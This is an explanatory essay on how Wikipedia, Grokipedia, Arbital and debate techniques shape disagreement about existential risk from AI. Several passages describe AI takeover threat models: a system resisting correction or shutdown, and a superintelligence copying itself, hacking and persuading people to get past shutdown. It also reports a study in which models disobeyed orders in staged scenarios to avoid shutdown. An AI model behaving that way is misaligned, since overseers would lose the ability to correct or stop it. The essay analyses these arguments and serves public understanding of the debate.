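# How the Design of Discussion Platforms Shapes Disagreement about AI Risk

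## Disagreement about AI risk and what a platform can do to it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization. Researchers, executives, politicians and members of the public disagree about how likely this is, and they conduct much of the argument online, in encyclopedia articles, forum threads and debate tools. Each site has its own affordances, which are the actions its interface makes easy, such as voting, replying, editing or attaching an objection to a claim. On a forum with an upvote button, a reader can show approval in a second but has to write a paragraph to explain which premise she rejects. On a site that files every objection beneath the claim it disputes, she can easily show which premise she rejects but may have no way to record how sure she is. Over thousands of users,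 these differences affect what a newcomer to the dispute sees.

### The claim and its doubters

The case for worry takes two main routes. One runs through people: AI could help a small group make a pathogen or a chemical weapon, or an accident with a powerful system could kill on a huge scale. The other runs through AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests, and most of the literature concerns this one. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out in roughly five steps:

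1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat.
2. Whatever its final goal, an AI system is likely to adopt certain intermediate goals that help with almost any other, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.
3. A system that can improve its own design might do so again and again until it far exceeds human intelligence. The usual name for the result is superintelligence.
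4. When people notice that the system is doing something they did not intend, and try to correct it or shut it down, it resists, because of step 2.
5. By then it can out-plan them, and they cannot regain control.

Estimates of the danger vary widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, revisits a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Answers also depend on the question. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, without mentioning extinction. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat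 of AI?* has the subtitle "Our survey suggests not."

In September 2026 the dispute reached a much larger public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day, but says he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how that would kill every human.

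### Three popular objections

Swoboda and colleagues collected the objections that critics raise most often in newspapers, interviews and blog posts, and rewrote three of them as numbered premises. The wording is their own, and no single critic necessarily accepts every premise of an argument. They conclude that none of the three arguments gives a compelling reason to set existential risk aside. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter asking AI labs to pause for six months, and that affiliation is relevant when weighing the conclusion.

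The distraction objection holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, the talk attracts investment, gives technology executives a dominant voice in policy, and turns companies and legislators toward future risks. Marcus holds a version of this objection. He thinks a decade of warnings has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and calls the extinction scenario a story that the industry imposed. Swoboda and colleagues answer that the causal link between the talk and these effects is missing. They argue that the success of ChatGPT better explains the investment and that politicians still legislate about present harms, as when California's governor signed bills on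 deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 American and British participants. Some read five headlines about AI catastrophe, others read headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result of borderline significance after correction, but the larger third experiment found no such drop. So reading a few headlines about catastrophe probably does not displace people's other worries. The objection, however, rests on premises about money, lobbying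 and legislation, which headline experiments cannot test. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction.

The argument from human frailty holds that AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, greed, poor foresight or malice. It concludes that societies need not spend much on scenarios of AI takeover, because they have reason to work on those failings anyway. Franzen (2026) has a similar outlook in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, where he is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill others than of AI itself. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a society can work on both human failings and AI takeover. They add that if every conceivable disaster counts as human frailty, including a failure to foresee what a superintelligence would do, then the argument is trivially true and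 gives no guidance on where to spend money. This is a good reply to the claim that takeover scenarios need little spending, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that work on misuse and carelessness is useful whichever side is right.

The checkpoints objection grants that superintelligence may be possible and may have goals that clash with human ones. It then lists the decisions people would still have to make before such a system could kill everyone: whether to build it, whether to hand over the resources it runs on, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down once it looks threatening. At each of these, people could step in. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". The neuroscientist Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would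 depend on people for energy and chips until the economy ran itself, and so would have reason to keep them alive. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, though mostly from malicious use.)

Swoboda and colleagues separate the decision to build a superintelligence from the decisions that come after it. Once it exists, they argue, it could make money on financial markets, gain access to weapons by hacking, copy itself to other machines and persuade people to help it, so later decisions would not stop it. They consider preventing its construction more promising. But that requires people to recognize a dangerous system in advance and every competitor to hold back, and no leading lab joined the 2023 pause.

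The first half of this reply relies heavily on a definition. If superintelligence means outdoing people at nearly everything, that includes getting past their precautions. A skeptic will answer that real systems arrive gradually, with weak and correctable ones first. The second half is a prediction about how companies and governments behave under competition. These are very different disagreements, and a site where users vote on the checkpoints objection as a single claim will mix them together.

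### A survey of why experts disagree

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, has put it below 1%. Such personal estimates are informally called P(doom). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) investigates why they differ so much. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 answered. He had taken transcripts of 42 interviews in which AI experts responded to the standard arguments for existential risk, used a language model to extract their objections, and turned the top nine into statements for respondents to rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

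The answers formed two clusters. Respondents who expected future AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, that warnings of catastrophe are overstated, and that developers should build human-level AI soon. Field calls this the "AI as a controllable tool" view. People with the opposing view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", favor caution and expect advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation. Across the whole sample, 35% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, the last of the five checkpoints, and 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks, so the two clusters overlap a good deal.

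Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of the people they disagreed with. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Among those familiar with scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

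The evidence that ignorance is the main cause of the disagreement is thin. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so the causation could run the other way. The safety researchers in the sample came mostly from the fellowship program that funded the study, and their nine average scores are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that there were only seven researchers. Field also gave respondents one of four short passages to read, three of them warnings about technology, and their ratings hardly changed. A five-minute excerpt is a weak intervention, but if ignorance were the main cause, one would expect the reading to have some effect.

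### Cruxes, and why a strong argument may miss them

If new information changes people's views so little, it may be because it addresses something those views do not rest on. A crux is a question on which the parties differ and whose answer would change the conclusion of at least one of them. *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017), posted on the forum LessWrong on behalf of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, describes a technique for finding a question that would change both people's minds. Two people who disagree about a statement A look for a statement B that they also disagree about. The person who believes A would give it up if B turned out false, and the person who rejects A would accept it if B turned out true. In Sabien's example, A is that pupils should wear school uniforms, and B is that uniforms smooth out class distinctions. Finding B already counts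 as success, since the two now agree on what the answer depends on.

A counterargument is a reason against a claim or one of its premises, and it need not be a crux for anyone. In an invented example, an engineer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20% and an economist puts it at 1%. Somebody posts a careful proof that no AI system could disable a certain kind of off switch. It is the strongest argument in the thread against the engineer's position, but she moves only to 19%, because she fears that companies racing each other will decline to press the switch. The economist would stay at 1% whether or not the proof held, because he expects companies to stop long before they build anything that needs such a switch. Whether the leading companies would halt after a clear warning sign matters more to both of them. If the companies would halt, the engineer drops to 3%, and if they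 would not, the economist rises to 15%. That question is a double crux, but quite possibly nobody in the thread has raised it, because it doesn't rebut anyone.

Debaters also have reasons to hide their cruxes. In *Double Crux*, a later handbook chapter, Sabien describes people who bury the real crux in a list of eleven supporting points so that opponents waste time on the other ten. Sabien also concedes that the technique has yet to be formally studied. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Double crux* asked what happens when two people accept different standards of evidence, and another suspected that the benefit comes mostly from giving people something to do other than win. The technique should suit AI risk fairly well, because *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of podcast interviews, traces the dispute more to forecasts and causal beliefs than to moral values.

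### Four things a platform can bring to the surface

A discussion site can make four things visible: objections, cruxes, the spread of opinion (how many people hold each view and how strongly), and common ground (what people on opposite sides both accept). Each needs its own design feature.

| What surfaces | What users need to be able to do | Example from the checkpoints dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
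| Objections | Attach a reason to the exact claim it attacks | A superintelligence could copy itself before anyone shuts it down |
| Cruxes | State what would change their minds | Would the leading companies halt after a clear warning sign? |
| Spread of opinion | Vote, or give a probability | 35% of Field's respondents think people can always turn off a misbehaving AI |
| Common ground | Endorse a statement that opponents also endorse | Human choices made before a superintelligence exists matter a great deal |

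A site that does well on one of these can do badly on the rest. A complete list of objections doesn't show how many people hold each one, and a chart of probabilities leaves out the reasons. Showing the spread of opinion can do harm if the display sorts people into two sides. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, examined the supposed split between an "ethics" camp worried about present harms and an "alignment" camp worried about extinction. They found one root difference, the probability each camp assigns to out-of-control AI, along with differences in values and academic culture. Both camps, they found, want regulation and doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously. Bristow and colleagues warn that when people see only two sides, they stereotype each other more easily and overlook positions that cut across the divide.

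### Why AI risk is hard for every design

A platform cannot quickly show whose forecasts of extinction from AI to trust by scoring them, as it could with weather forecasts, which can be checked the next day. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 1%. Surviving the decade has a probability of 0.90 under the first forecast and 0.99 under the second, so survival would favor the skeptic by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Earlier signs help only if both sides agree beforehand on how to interpret them. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described current systems as showing early signs of the capabilities that loss of control would require, at levels too low to enable it. Both worried readers and skeptics can cite that finding in support of their views.

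The length of the argument causes a different problem. Critics attack it at different points: El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, goes through the intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment in turn, while Marcus concentrates on the last part, from a hostile machine to the death of everyone. People can also end up far apart without any one step being responsible. If one person gives each of the five steps a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier steps have happened, all five together have a probability of about 33%. If a skeptic gives each step 60%, the result is about 8%, a fourfold difference. Accepting the other person's estimate for any single step would move the skeptic only from 8% to 10%, so no step is much of a crux for him. Sabien's essay allows for this case, where someone has perhaps eight partial cruxes and any five of them would be enough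 to change their mind, and recommends saying so and carrying on. Two people at a whiteboard can do that, but a website would have to collect an estimate from every user for every step, and most users will not fill in five boxes when another site asks for one click.

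## Wikipedia: neutrality rules and the article on AI risk

Wikipedia asks its users for neither a probability nor a vote. Anyone who dislikes its account of AI risk has to change the text, and whoever dislikes the change can undo it. Each subject gets one article, and the rules forbid breakaway articles that cover the same ground from one side, so a skeptic and a worried researcher have to work on the same sentences. (Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, let rival versions of a page stand side by side.)

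### What happens to an edit

Wikipedia's neutral point of view rule requires articles to describe disputes without taking sides. Part of this rule, called due weight, gives each view roughly as much room as it has in reliable sources, meaning publications with a reputation for checking facts and correcting mistakes. Another rule, no original research, bars editors from adding their own analysis, including any conclusion they reach by combining two reliable sources when neither source draws it.

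Suppose the author of the invented proof that no AI system could disable a certain kind of off switch adds it to the article on AI risk. Another editor removes it for lack of a source. The author cites her own blog post, and the editor removes it again, because Wikipedia generally accepts self-published work only from established experts whose work independent publishers have already published. She then cites an engineering paper on the switch and a separate paper on AI systems that resist shutdown, and writes that together they show the danger to be overstated. Both papers are acceptable sources, but the conclusion is her own, so it counts as original research. Once a journal publishes her argument, she can add a sentence that attributes it to her by name. The editors then argue about how long the passage should be and where it belongs on the talk page, the discussion page attached to every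 article.

Nobody has had to decide whether the switch would work. The Wikipedia editor Rhododendrites (2025), in *With Grokipedia, top-down control of knowledge is new again*, describes this as moving the "locus of dispute from truth itself to which sources to use". This helps with a subject like AI risk, because two people who will never agree about superintelligence may well agree on whether a journal has peer review. The argument can still be long. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 142 rewrites of 39 facts in the entry on clean coal technology over three years, and an estimate that 40% of all Wikipedia edits go to coordination between editors.

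### The article on existential risk from AI

In 2016 a set of criticisms was removed from the article because they had no citations, and editors on the talk page began looking for published ones. Both steps follow from Wikipedia's rules, which require whoever wants to include material to find a source for it. This was probably harder for the skeptics. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), published by a university press, already made the case for worry, while critics have made many of their objections in interviews and blog posts, where Swoboda and colleagues collected them, so even common objections can be hard to cite.

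Editors have also raised conflict-of-interest complaints on related pages. Wikipedia expects people to disclose a close connection to a subject and discourages them from editing the article about it directly. In a field this small, the people who know the literature best often work for the organizations that the articles describe, or take money from the same funders. The articles lose expertise if these people are kept out, but critics have a reason to distrust the text if they take part. Settling a complaint about who wrote a sentence also doesn't establish whether the sentence is right.

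By late 2026 the article contained well over a dozen objections. Some appear next to the claim they attack. After the passage on the intelligence explosion, the article gives the economist Robin Hanson's reply that an AI would have to become vastly better at software innovation than the rest of the world combined. After the orthogonality thesis (Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal), it gives the writer Michael Chorost's answer that a machine able to imagine covering the Earth in solar panels would know that doing so was wrong. Other objections are grouped much later, in a series of paragraphs about skeptics, including Andrew Ng's 2015 remark that the worry is like fretting about overpopulation on Mars, and the claim by Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, that there is no chance of the world ending in 2030.

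Wikipedia's policy discourages sorting material by viewpoint, and the two placements show why this matters. When Hanson's objection appears beside Bostrom's argument, readers can see which step Hanson disputes. Ng's quip and Huang's denial don't address any particular step, so readers learn from them mainly that well-known people disagree.

The order of two sentences in the article's opening paragraph raises a different problem. One gives Yann LeCun's view that machines will have no drive toward self-preservation unless people program it in. The next reports a 2025 study by Anthropic in which AI models sometimes broke laws and disobeyed orders to avoid being shut down. A skeptic could fairly complain that this order makes the study look like a refutation of LeCun's view, although the study used staged scenarios. Both sentences have good sources, and the sourcing rules don't cover their order.

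Wikipedia's sourcing rules exclude forum posts, comment threads, most blogs, and preprints by people without an established reputation, which is where specialists on both sides conduct much of their detailed argument about AI risk. A careful twenty-page rebuttal by an unknown engineer stays out until a journalist or an academic writes about it, while one line from Huang gets in because he is famous enough for the press to report it. The rules also keep out a great deal of nonsense, and volunteers could hardly judge every forum post on its merits. But they select for the publisher's standing, which is only loosely related to the strength of an objection.

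The article comes close to naming cruxes in two places. Its first paragraph lists three questions the debate depends on: whether AI can reach the capabilities that extinction would require, how fast it could improve itself, and whether methods for keeping it aligned with human values will work. But the article does not explain which answers would change whose mind. The second place is an account of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who left Google in 2023. He had thought that superhuman AI was at least 30 to 50 years away, and he became more worried once he concluded that it might be much closer. Timing was a crux for Hinton, and apparently also for the researchers who dismissed the danger that same year because they were confident that human-level AI was a long way off. The article discusses these two cases far apart and does not connect them.

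An editor who noticed the connection would have trouble adding it. The statement "the two sides mainly disagree about timing" is an analysis, and under the rule against original research somebody has to publish it elsewhere first. Field's survey is one such publication, but the article gives it a single sentence, on its two clusters of experts. The article omits the figures on how many respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, which might help a reader understand the clusters. It also reports which scholars make the distraction objection but leaves out the experiments with headlines in which Hoes and Gilardi tested part of it. Any editor could add those experiments, since a journal article would satisfy the rule. Within the limits of the rule, the article's content depends on what volunteers find time to add.

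### Do opposed editors write better articles?

Requiring opponents to edit the same text could produce a better article or an endless quarrel. The best-known evidence comes from American politics. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019), Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues used the complete edit history of English Wikipedia up to December 2016 to study 20,947 pages on politics, 162,085 on social issues and 49,530 on science.

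To estimate each editor's politics, the researchers counted the bytes of text the editor had added to pages on American conservatism and on American liberalism, then placed the editor on a scale from −1 (only liberal pages) to +1 (only conservative pages). Editors who had made few such edits stayed near zero. The researchers measured a team's polarization as the variance of its members' scores. To measure article quality, they used a machine-learning model built by Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, that assigns each article one of six grades from "stub" to "featured article".

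More polarized teams had better articles in all three areas, after adjustment for article length, number of edits, number of editors and the editors' experience. One extra unit of polarization multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 18.6 for politics, 2.1 for social issues and 1.9 for science. (The paper's own table gives slightly different figures for politics and science, 18.9 and 1.8.)

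The odds ratio of 18.6 is for a one-unit rise in variance, which is a very large change. On a scale from −1 to +1, a variance of one means that half the team sits at each extreme, and the variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the regression used the raw variance, a rise of 0.04 would increase the odds of a better grade by about 12%, which is still a useful improvement.

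The talk pages give some idea of why. Shi and colleagues compared the most polarized third of teams with the least polarized third, and found that the polarized teams covered a 5.6% narrower range of subjects but used a 23.4% wider vocabulary. They also argued at greater length, had fewer toxic exchanges and cited Wikipedia's policies more often. In the University of Chicago's *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*, James Evans, one of the researchers, says Wikipedia works because people can appeal to its rules, and that a community without them risks shorter, more toxic conversations.

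The evidence is weak in places. The researchers checked their measure of politics against a survey of editors, and the correlation was 0.35 among the 28 Americans who named a party. The study is also observational, so good articles may simply attract a wider range of people. The quality model grades features of the text, so a "featured" grade does not show that the losing side got a fair hearing.

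The result is even harder to apply to AI risk. Counting an editor's bytes on "red" and "blue" pages doesn't measure their views on superintelligence, and the split between worriers and skeptics does not match the one between parties. Bristow and colleagues found several positions even within the familiar two camps. In the political articles, the average politics of an article's editors moved toward the center as more people joined. A specialist article has fewer potential editors, and they may lean toward the worried side, because people who think AI extinction is science fiction have little reason to edit a page about it. Opponents on Wikipedia still share rules and can't keep their own version of the article, which could help, but how much it has helped on this article is unknown.

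### Does due weight take sides?

Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, thinks the neutrality rule itself has gone wrong. In 2002 he drafted a version under which no article could "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". The current rule instead asks for fair and proportionate coverage of significant views from reliable sources. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Sanger objects that well-informed people disagree about which views are significant. He says they disagree even more about which sources are reliable, so a neutrality rule that depends on a prior list of reliable sources will share any bias in that list. He also argues that warning against "false balance" means picking a winner before the discussion has started. He calls the resulting outlook GASP, for globalist, academic, secular and progressive.

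One of his examples is the theory that the virus behind COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Wikipedia editors at first treated it as a conspiracy theory or refused to mention it. He complains that in June 2025 an article on the virus's origin still said that no evidence supported the theory, although many scientists by then considered it plausible.

One reply is that equal space creates a false balance, which also misleads. If an article on vaccines gave half its length to the claim that they cause autism, readers would conclude that the evidence was evenly split. Sanger accepts some of this, since he grants that no encyclopedia can include every crank. The disagreement is therefore about who decides which views to include and how strict they should be. Rhododendrites adds that anyone who considers universities, science and the press biased will inevitably see the same bias in a work that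 summarizes them. The essay also concedes to critics that Wikipedia's list of sources whose reliability editors often discuss has encouraged people to cite a line in a table when they should be arguing the individual case.

The reply is strong for vaccines, because editors can weight views by a body of evidence. AI risk has no comparable evidence, since researchers' estimates of the danger are very far apart and nobody can check the forecasts in time. Without a settled expert view, editors can only assign due weight by counting how many people hold each position, and the result depends on which group they count. Machine-learning researchers, AI safety specialists, philosophers and the public would each give a different mix. An editor who picks one of these groups has therefore partly decided the answer, quite possibly without noticing. Sanger's objection is stronger for AI risk than for most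 of the topics he chose.

Sanger's remedy would not remove the difficulty, because editors who hide which side they favor must still decide which sides exist. He says that a text is neutral only relative to some range of opinions, so an American encyclopedia can take the right to own guns for granted while a British one cannot. People in the "ethics" camp would regard an article with nine paragraphs on takeover scenarios and one on present-day harms as taking a side, even if its wording never implied a verdict on AI risk.

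Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes to measure neutrality by asking the people concerned. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025), he calls the standard "maximum equal approval" and presents it as a way to quantify Wikipedia's neutrality rule. He designed it for AI systems that answer controversial questions, but it works for any text. Researchers show a draft to people on each side and ask whether it fairly represents their view among others, not whether they agree with it or would have written it that way. The best draft is the one with the highest level of approval that every side reaches.

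Suppose that 80% of worried readers and 30% of skeptics think the first draft of an article treats them fairly. A second draft gets 55% from each group, and a third gets 20% from each. The second is the best of the three, since too few skeptics approve of the first and too few readers in either group approve of the third. A fourth draft then gets 70% from worried readers and 60% from skeptics. Stray's definition asks for the same percentage on each side, which favors the second draft. His practical recipe is to take the highest level that all sides reach, which favors the fourth, because both sides like it better than the second. The fourth seems the sensible choice, but choosing it means judging drafts by the approval of the least satisfied side, so equality matters less than the standard's name suggests.

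This test would be easy to run on the AI-risk article, and far more direct than grading the article by machine. Unlike Wikipedia's due-weight rule, which gives a small group a small share of the text, equal approval counts every group the same whatever its size. Stray regards this as a merit because it protects minorities. Somebody still has to decide which groups are large or important enough to ask, and Stray acknowledges that Wikipedia's editors face the same cutoff with fringe views. A draft that wins when only the worried and the skeptical are asked might lose if people who care mainly about bias and surveillance were added.

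Approval measures fairness, and it reflects accuracy only if the respondents care about accuracy and can judge it. Many of Field's respondents did not know the other side's standard vocabulary, so some of them might approve a garbled version of an argument they had never seen in its proper form. Stray expects that on a sufficiently bitter question, even the best text might get only 20% approval from each side.

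### Language models and the neutrality rule

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether language models can apply Wikipedia's well-documented neutrality rule to real edits. They drew on a collection of sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged as biased between 2004 and 2019, each paired with the editor's neutral rewrite. In the first experiment, three models (ChatGPT 3.5, Mistral-Medium and GPT-4) classified edits as biased or neutral. The prompt gave them a minimal definition of neutrality, Wikipedia's own guidelines, or the guidelines plus details about biased language, with or without ten worked examples.

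The best combination of model and prompt was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the average was 58%. Supplying Wikipedia's guidelines made no significant difference. The models also erred in opposite directions. ChatGPT 3.5 labeled 83% of the edits biased when given no examples, while Mistral-Medium tended to label them neutral. Loaded words misled the models. For example, they marked a sentence as biased because it contained the word "hypocrite", although the sentence only reported what an advertisement had called Barack Obama.

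In the second experiment, GPT-4 rewrote 200 biased edits under four sets of instructions. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. On average it changed about 14 words, while the human editors changed about 4, and it added more words than it removed. The researchers then showed pairs of rewrites to 147 Americans without saying who wrote which, and the participants picked the AI version as more neutral in about 70% of cases.

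That preference is hard to interpret because the AI versions were also more fluent, and a smoother sentence may seem fairer. In some cases, though, the model did apply the rule better. When a text said that a herbal clinic "can treat" certain conditions, the human editor changed it to "treats", which is worse, while one AI version had "claims to treat". Still, a Wikipedia editor would have to check every extra change, some of which add new claims.

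Much stronger models have replaced these three, so the 64% is weak evidence of what AI can do now. The experiments also tested only biased wording, which is seldom the hard part of covering AI risk neutrally. An article can be free of loaded adjectives and still give a view three times the space it deserves. To detect that, a model would need to know the literature and have an answer to Sanger's question about whose opinions count.

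### Encyclopedias written by AI

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025, with 885,279 articles generated by its language model Grok. Musk promotes it as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly all of it within days and compared it with Wikipedia. (Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for a Wikimedia company.) About 56% of the articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, and these were close copies. The rest differed more and were far longer. The adapted articles come with a public log of Grok's changes. The others have no log, so readers cannot see how the text was produced, as they can on Wikipedia from the edit history and talk page.

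Grokipedia has about twice as many citations as Wikipedia, but their quality is lower. Sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable make up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations, compared with 2.9% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while English Wikipedia cited neither. Because Sanger disputes Wikipedia's own list of sources, Triedman and Mantzarlis repeated the comparison with reliability scores from outside experts and got much the same result. They also found that articles on elected officials and controversial topics differed more from the Wikipedia originals than other articles did.

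How Grok chooses its sources is less clear. When Rhododendrites asked the chatbot, it produced a table showing a preference for primary documents and posts on Musk's social network X. Another Wikipedia editor asked the same question and got a different table, with numerical weights that appeared to be made up. Chatbots don't reliably describe how they work, so the citation counts are better evidence.

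Two further studies looked at slant. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, a 2026 comparison of articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, found, according to its abstract, that Grok mostly kept the narrative structure of the Wikipedia originals but wrote in a more moralizing and conflict-oriented tone. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four language models rate both sites' articles on 1,394 politicians, from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor". By these ratings, 39% of the Grokipedia articles were biased, compared with 29.7% of the Wikipedia ones. Grokipedia's articles were more favorable to politicians on the economic right, and Wikipedia's to social liberals.

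All four models rated Grokipedia as less neutral, including Grok, though Grok saw the smallest gap. This agreement is the most persuasive part of the result, because the models otherwise differed widely. Claude considered only 25% of the articles neutral, while the Chinese model DeepSeek considered 86.9% neutral, so the percentage of articles rated biased depends heavily on the choice of judges. Vlahos and colleagues had based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's, which might have favored Wikipedia, but when they dropped the definition for a sample of 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. By then, the average length of these Grokipedia articles had fallen from about 15,500 words in the first version to 6,500 in the next, so some findings about the launch version may be out of date.

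These studies concern politicians and controversial subjects in general, so applying them to AI risk is an inference. If Grok rewrites contested topics most heavily, it is likely to change the article on AI risk. Musk, its owner, also has an unusually direct stake in the subject. He signed the 2023 pause letter, has resisted calls for regulation, and sells the model that writes the encyclopedia. On Wikipedia, an xAI employee who wanted to rewrite the article on AI risk would have to declare a conflict of interest, and a skeptic or a worried researcher could revert the changes.

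Longterm Wiki, another AI-written reference work, specializes in AI risk. The operator of such a site can use the forum posts that Wikipedia excludes, and a model can read thousands of them, so the site could present objections that Wikipedia's readers never see. It could also state a crux of the disagreement that no journal has published, since no rule forbids original research. But when a model summarizes both sides, no opponent has to accept the wording, so the operator would need another way to learn whether skeptics recognize their own arguments in the text.

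## Arbital: a wiki built to explain AI alignment and record disagreement

Arbital, a startup's website its founders worked on from 2015 to 2017, let readers object to a text without rewriting it. Readers could put a probability on a disputed claim, and others could see who had chosen which number. The idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. The programmer Alexei Andreev turned the idea down in 2014, after finding a "huge graveyard" of similar projects, but changed his mind in January 2015. Most of what outsiders know about the project's collapse comes from Andreev's *Arbital postmortem* (2018) and the long discussion beneath it.

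### The plan

Yudkowsky's design had five parts, which the team planned to work on in roughly this order: explanations, debate, notifications, rating and karma. Each page would explain one concept, and the site would pick a sequence of pages based on what the reader already knew. Debate would happen in one central place. Notifications would alert users to replies and edits. The rating system would separate good pages and comments from bad ones and resist cheating. Karma would score users and determine what they were allowed to do.

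In *Fixing online discussion* (2016), Andreev imagined a world in which people would need to argue only once about whether vitamin D3 is a better supplement than vitamin D2, because anyone who raised the question later would find the answer already there. In his vision page on Arbital, Yudkowsky similarly hoped that people could say "just check Arbital" to settle questions about the current state of a debate, as they say "just check Wikipedia" to settle questions about the population of Melbourne. He put explanations first because a single link for each concept would already reduce repetition in online arguments.

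The founders most wanted to explain AI safety, but they reasoned that a site devoted only to that subject, and written mostly by Yudkowsky, would never become widely used or trusted. In 2016 they therefore made intuitive explanations of mathematics their main topic. This was a sensible way to seek credibility, but it delayed any test of the debating tools, because people rarely disagree about topics like logarithms.

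### Prerequisites and lenses

Arbital pages listed their "requisites", the concepts a reader needed first. *Arbital features* (Andreev, 2015) gives the example of a page on integrals that requires the page on derivatives. Readers could mark at the bottom of a page that they understood it, and the software checked those marks against the requirements of other pages.

Requisites could have been useful for AI risk, since most of Field's respondents did not know what instrumental convergence meant. A page on why an AI might resist being switched off could list that concept as a requisite and send such readers to an explanation first, which would help separate people who reject the argument from people who have never encountered it. But marking a requisite recorded only that the reader understood it, so someone who understood instrumental convergence and thought it false would tick the same box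 as someone who believed it.

A lens was an alternative version of a page, displayed as a tab. The main page on derivatives might use limits and formal notation, and a lens might use tangents and pictures. According to Arbital's guide to lenses, writers should add one for a different audience, or when they could write a clearly better version. In the guide's example, a rewrite of a rambling page gets more likes than the original and becomes the main page. The guide advised against adding a lens to express disagreement with a page. Someone who rejected a page's conclusion about global warming, for example, should vote against it or write a separate page.

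So the lenses competed on clarity, while rival conclusions went on separate pages that readers had to find. For example, François Chollet, the inventor of the programming library Keras, wrote an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. *By Editor*, an index of Arbital's pages, lists one where Yudkowsky gives what he considers the standard replies. Readers of that page met Chollet's argument through his opponent. Arbital had no single shared article, like Wikipedia's, that both men would have had to accept.

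### Claims

Late in 2016 the team turned from explanations to discussion and built its new design around claims, which were pages that each stated a single proposition. Readers gave a probability for factual claims ("Vitamin D helps prevent cancer") and a degree of agreement for claims about what to do ("Countries with unstable currencies should switch to Bitcoin"). Hovering over a cluster of votes showed the voters' names. Bloggers could embed claims in their posts, and other writers could reuse them. Readers could separately like a page to recognize good work, whether or not they agreed with it.

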